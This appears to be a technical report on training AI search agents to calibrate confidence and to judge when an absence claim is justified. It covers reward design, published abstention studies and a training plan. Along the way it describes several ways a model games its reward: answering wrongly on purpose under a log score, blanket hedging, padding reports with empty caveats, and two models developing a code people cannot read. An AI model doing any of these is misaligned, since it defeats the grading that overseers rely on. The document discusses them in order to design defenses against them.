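A correct answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% costs 0.81. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward works out to

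$$p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The model gets the highest reward by stating $q=p$. That reward is $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated but would get zero reward.

The logarithmic score, another common measure of calibration, lacks this property. With it, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct would receive $0.5-0.69=-0.19$ on average. The deliberately wrong answer would still receive 0, so the model could increase its reward by being wrong on purpose.

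Damani and colleagues trained a model on questions after removing none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. Under an ordinary accuracy reward, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 37 percentage points. The calibration reward cut this to 3 points, with about the same accuracy (62%, compared with 63%). This is encouraging for research agents, because much of the uncertainty came from missing documents. But the model was judging whether its answer was right, not whether something exists.

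A calibration reward also does little to teach a model to read about coverage if nearly everything it is asked about in training is absent. In the earlier training set, where 95% of the things do not exist, a model that always answers "no" with 95% confidence gets an average reward of 0.9025. A model that correctly answers "no" with 100% confidence for complete sources and 90% for partial ones gets 0.905, only 0.0025 more. If the thing existed in half of the cases with a partial source, the advantage of reading about coverage would be 0.0625, 25 times as much. The developer should therefore include many worlds in which the missing part of a source contains the thing.

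### How training changed search agents

*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with four search agents that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning. For each of 28,493 runs, a grading model labeled whether the evidence was good and whether each step of reasoning was based on it.

The ordinary model matched its reasoning to the quality of the evidence better than the trained agents did. About 49% of its reasoning steps relied on the retrieved evidence when that evidence was partly adequate, and 64% when it was good. The share rose only from 50% to 55% for ASearcher, the trained agent with the most accurate answers, and from 10% to 14% for Search-R1, another trained agent.

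Yet the trained agents answered without good evidence less often, in 35.3% of runs compared with 63.1% for the ordinary model. But they also failed to answer despite good evidence more often, in 8.5% of runs compared with 3.0%. The 76.5% that *DoGBench* quotes from the same paper is hard to reconcile with the 35.3%.

The grader's instructions may exaggerate the decline in reasoning. Under them, a step that contains only a plan, such as "I will look up the winner next", counts as unsupported because it makes no factual claim. An agent that writes mostly plans would score poorly even if it read its evidence carefully.

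The lower rate of answering on poor evidence also doesn't show that the agents had learned to admit ignorance, because they may have found good evidence more often. This explanation would fit the results in *EchoSpec*, where accuracy rewards sharply reduced abstention. A developer should therefore check separately how well the agent searches, whether its stated reasons match its evidence, and whether it answers "unknown" when the search fails.

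The finished *EchoSpec* agent was better than the untrained model at finding evidence but worse at abstaining when there was none. With eight false copies present, it retrieved the true passage in 26% of runs, compared with 7% for the untrained model. When the researchers removed the evidence, it abstained on 38% of questions, compared with 49%. It also abstained on 28% of questions when the evidence was available, though in some of those cases it may not have found the evidence. One likely reason it guessed is that the penalty for a wrong answer was only 0.1, which makes guessing worthwhile at any confidence above 9% on a question that has an answer.

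### Failures to watch for

Blanket hedging is the easiest failure to produce by accident. As *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) explains, a model earns the reward for abstaining just by abstaining, but when the evidence is sufficient it must both accept the evidence and answer correctly to be rewarded. The paper's remedy is to mix irrelevant material into sufficient evidence so that the model practices answering from untidy documents. For absence claims, the developer can put a complete register among 19 irrelevant pages and keep "no" as the right answer.

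The same training data can also have very different effects on different models. When Zhang, Fan and colleagues made 30% of the training questions unanswerable, an agent trained from scratch refused 52% of test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47% to 31%. An agent fine-tuned beforehand refused only 2%. A mixture that works for one model therefore needs to be tested again on the next.

A model can also learn to react to cue words such as "complete". Training data therefore needs traps like CROWN-QA's, in which the text mentions a complete source that may not have supplied the listed facts. The developer can check for such cues with a simple program that predicts the right answer from the words in the source's description, without seeing the question. If each source appears equally often with "no" and "unknown", the program should do no better than chance. Yang and colleagues similarly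 checked their true and false copies. Their program scored between 0.60 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some clues remained even after careful matching.

Padding is harder to detect automatically. If a grader rewards any mention of limits, the agent can add "other cases may exist" to every paragraph. One possible defense is to have a second model read only the report and estimate the probability that the thing the agent searched for exists. The developer then scores the report by how close this estimate is to the right probability for that world. A caveat that appears in every report can't help the reader tell a strong search from a weak one, so it doesn't raise the score, and a small length penalty would discourage it. The developer should also check with human readers, because the two models could develop a code that people don't understand.

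### Will the skill carry over?

An agent could learn to judge invented registers and still write "shipping accidents are rare" in a real report. Calibration training has carried over in part to new kinds of questions. On six kinds that Damani and colleagues had not used in training, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21 percentage points after calibration training, compared with 46 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 40 before any training. On familiar questions, the gap after calibration training was 3 points. When they added a short round of fine-tuning before calibration training in mathematics, accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly.

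Agents trained with *EchoSpec* still resisted false copies when given search engines they had never used, though the questions were still of the same kind. In the same tests, the released agent from *To Answer or to Abstain* never abstained when a question's evidence was missing, even though it had been trained to. Yang and colleagues used that agent's own prompt, so an unfamiliar instruction doesn't explain the failure.

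Experiments at Anthropic on ethical behavior suggest that the choice of training examples matters. Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training directly on cases like the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Similarly, a developer could train a model to advise a colleague on whether a search justifies the word "never", and explain why. Statistical judgment may not respond to training in the same way as ethical conduct, so the developer would need to compare this approach with training on ordinary pairs.

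Jack Lindsey (December 2026), however, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This evidence also concerns behavior other than taking account of a sample. The experiments on abstention and calibration are limited by model size, since the trained models had at most 8 billion parameters. Much larger models might transfer the skill better, or might need less training to begin with.

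### A training plan

A developer could proceed in this order:

1. **Measure the untrained model.** Use both a plain prompt and one that states the coverage rule and asks for reasoning. If the better prompt is enough, stop there.
2. **Generate the worlds.** Vary how common the thing is, what each source covers and how the search selects documents. Record the right verdict and probability for each world.
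3. **Write matched questions.** Give each type of source both "no" and "unknown" as right answers, and include things that the agent can find. Add frequency questions with the same documents and different selection processes.
4. **Fine-tune on a few thousand checked answers.** Include advice to other people in some of them. Discard any answer that relies on coverage information the model didn't have.
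5. **Use reinforcement learning.** Score the verdict by whether the evidence justified it and the probability by the Brier score. Check that the training method preserves the size of the penalties.
6. **Let the agent search.** Hide some coverage notes a few clicks away, and reward answers that depend on finding them.
7. **Mix in ordinary work throughout.** The model should keep practicing questions that have plain answers.

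The final tests should use material that the developer has kept out of training:

| Held-out test | What a poor result would reveal |
|---|---|
| Familiar subjects with new names for the sources | The model learned cue words |
| New subjects, such as patents or bird sightings | The skill is tied to laboratory accidents |
| A new selection process, such as deleted records | The model learned one correction |
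| Real proceedings and drug labels | The skill is tied to invented documents |
| Ordinary research requests that don't mention coverage | The model uses the skill only when the prompt asks for it |
| General questions and long reports | Training damaged other abilities or added padding |

The developer should set the criteria for stopping before training begins. A sensible target is for the model to get a clearly larger share of held-out pairs right, with neither over-closure nor under-closure worse than at the start. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error on that share is about 2 percentage points, so the developer shouldn't base decisions on smaller gains. Training can end after three checks in a row with no further gain.

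Training should end early if the model starts answering "unknown" more often for complete sources, or if accuracy on ordinary questions falls by more than the developer agreed to accept. If scores rise on familiar source names but not on new ones, more training on the same data will probably make the problem worse, and the developer should change the examples. The checks during training need a set of questions separate from the final test. If a developer uses the final test to pick the best of 20 saved versions, the winning score will probably be too high because it was selected for being the highest.
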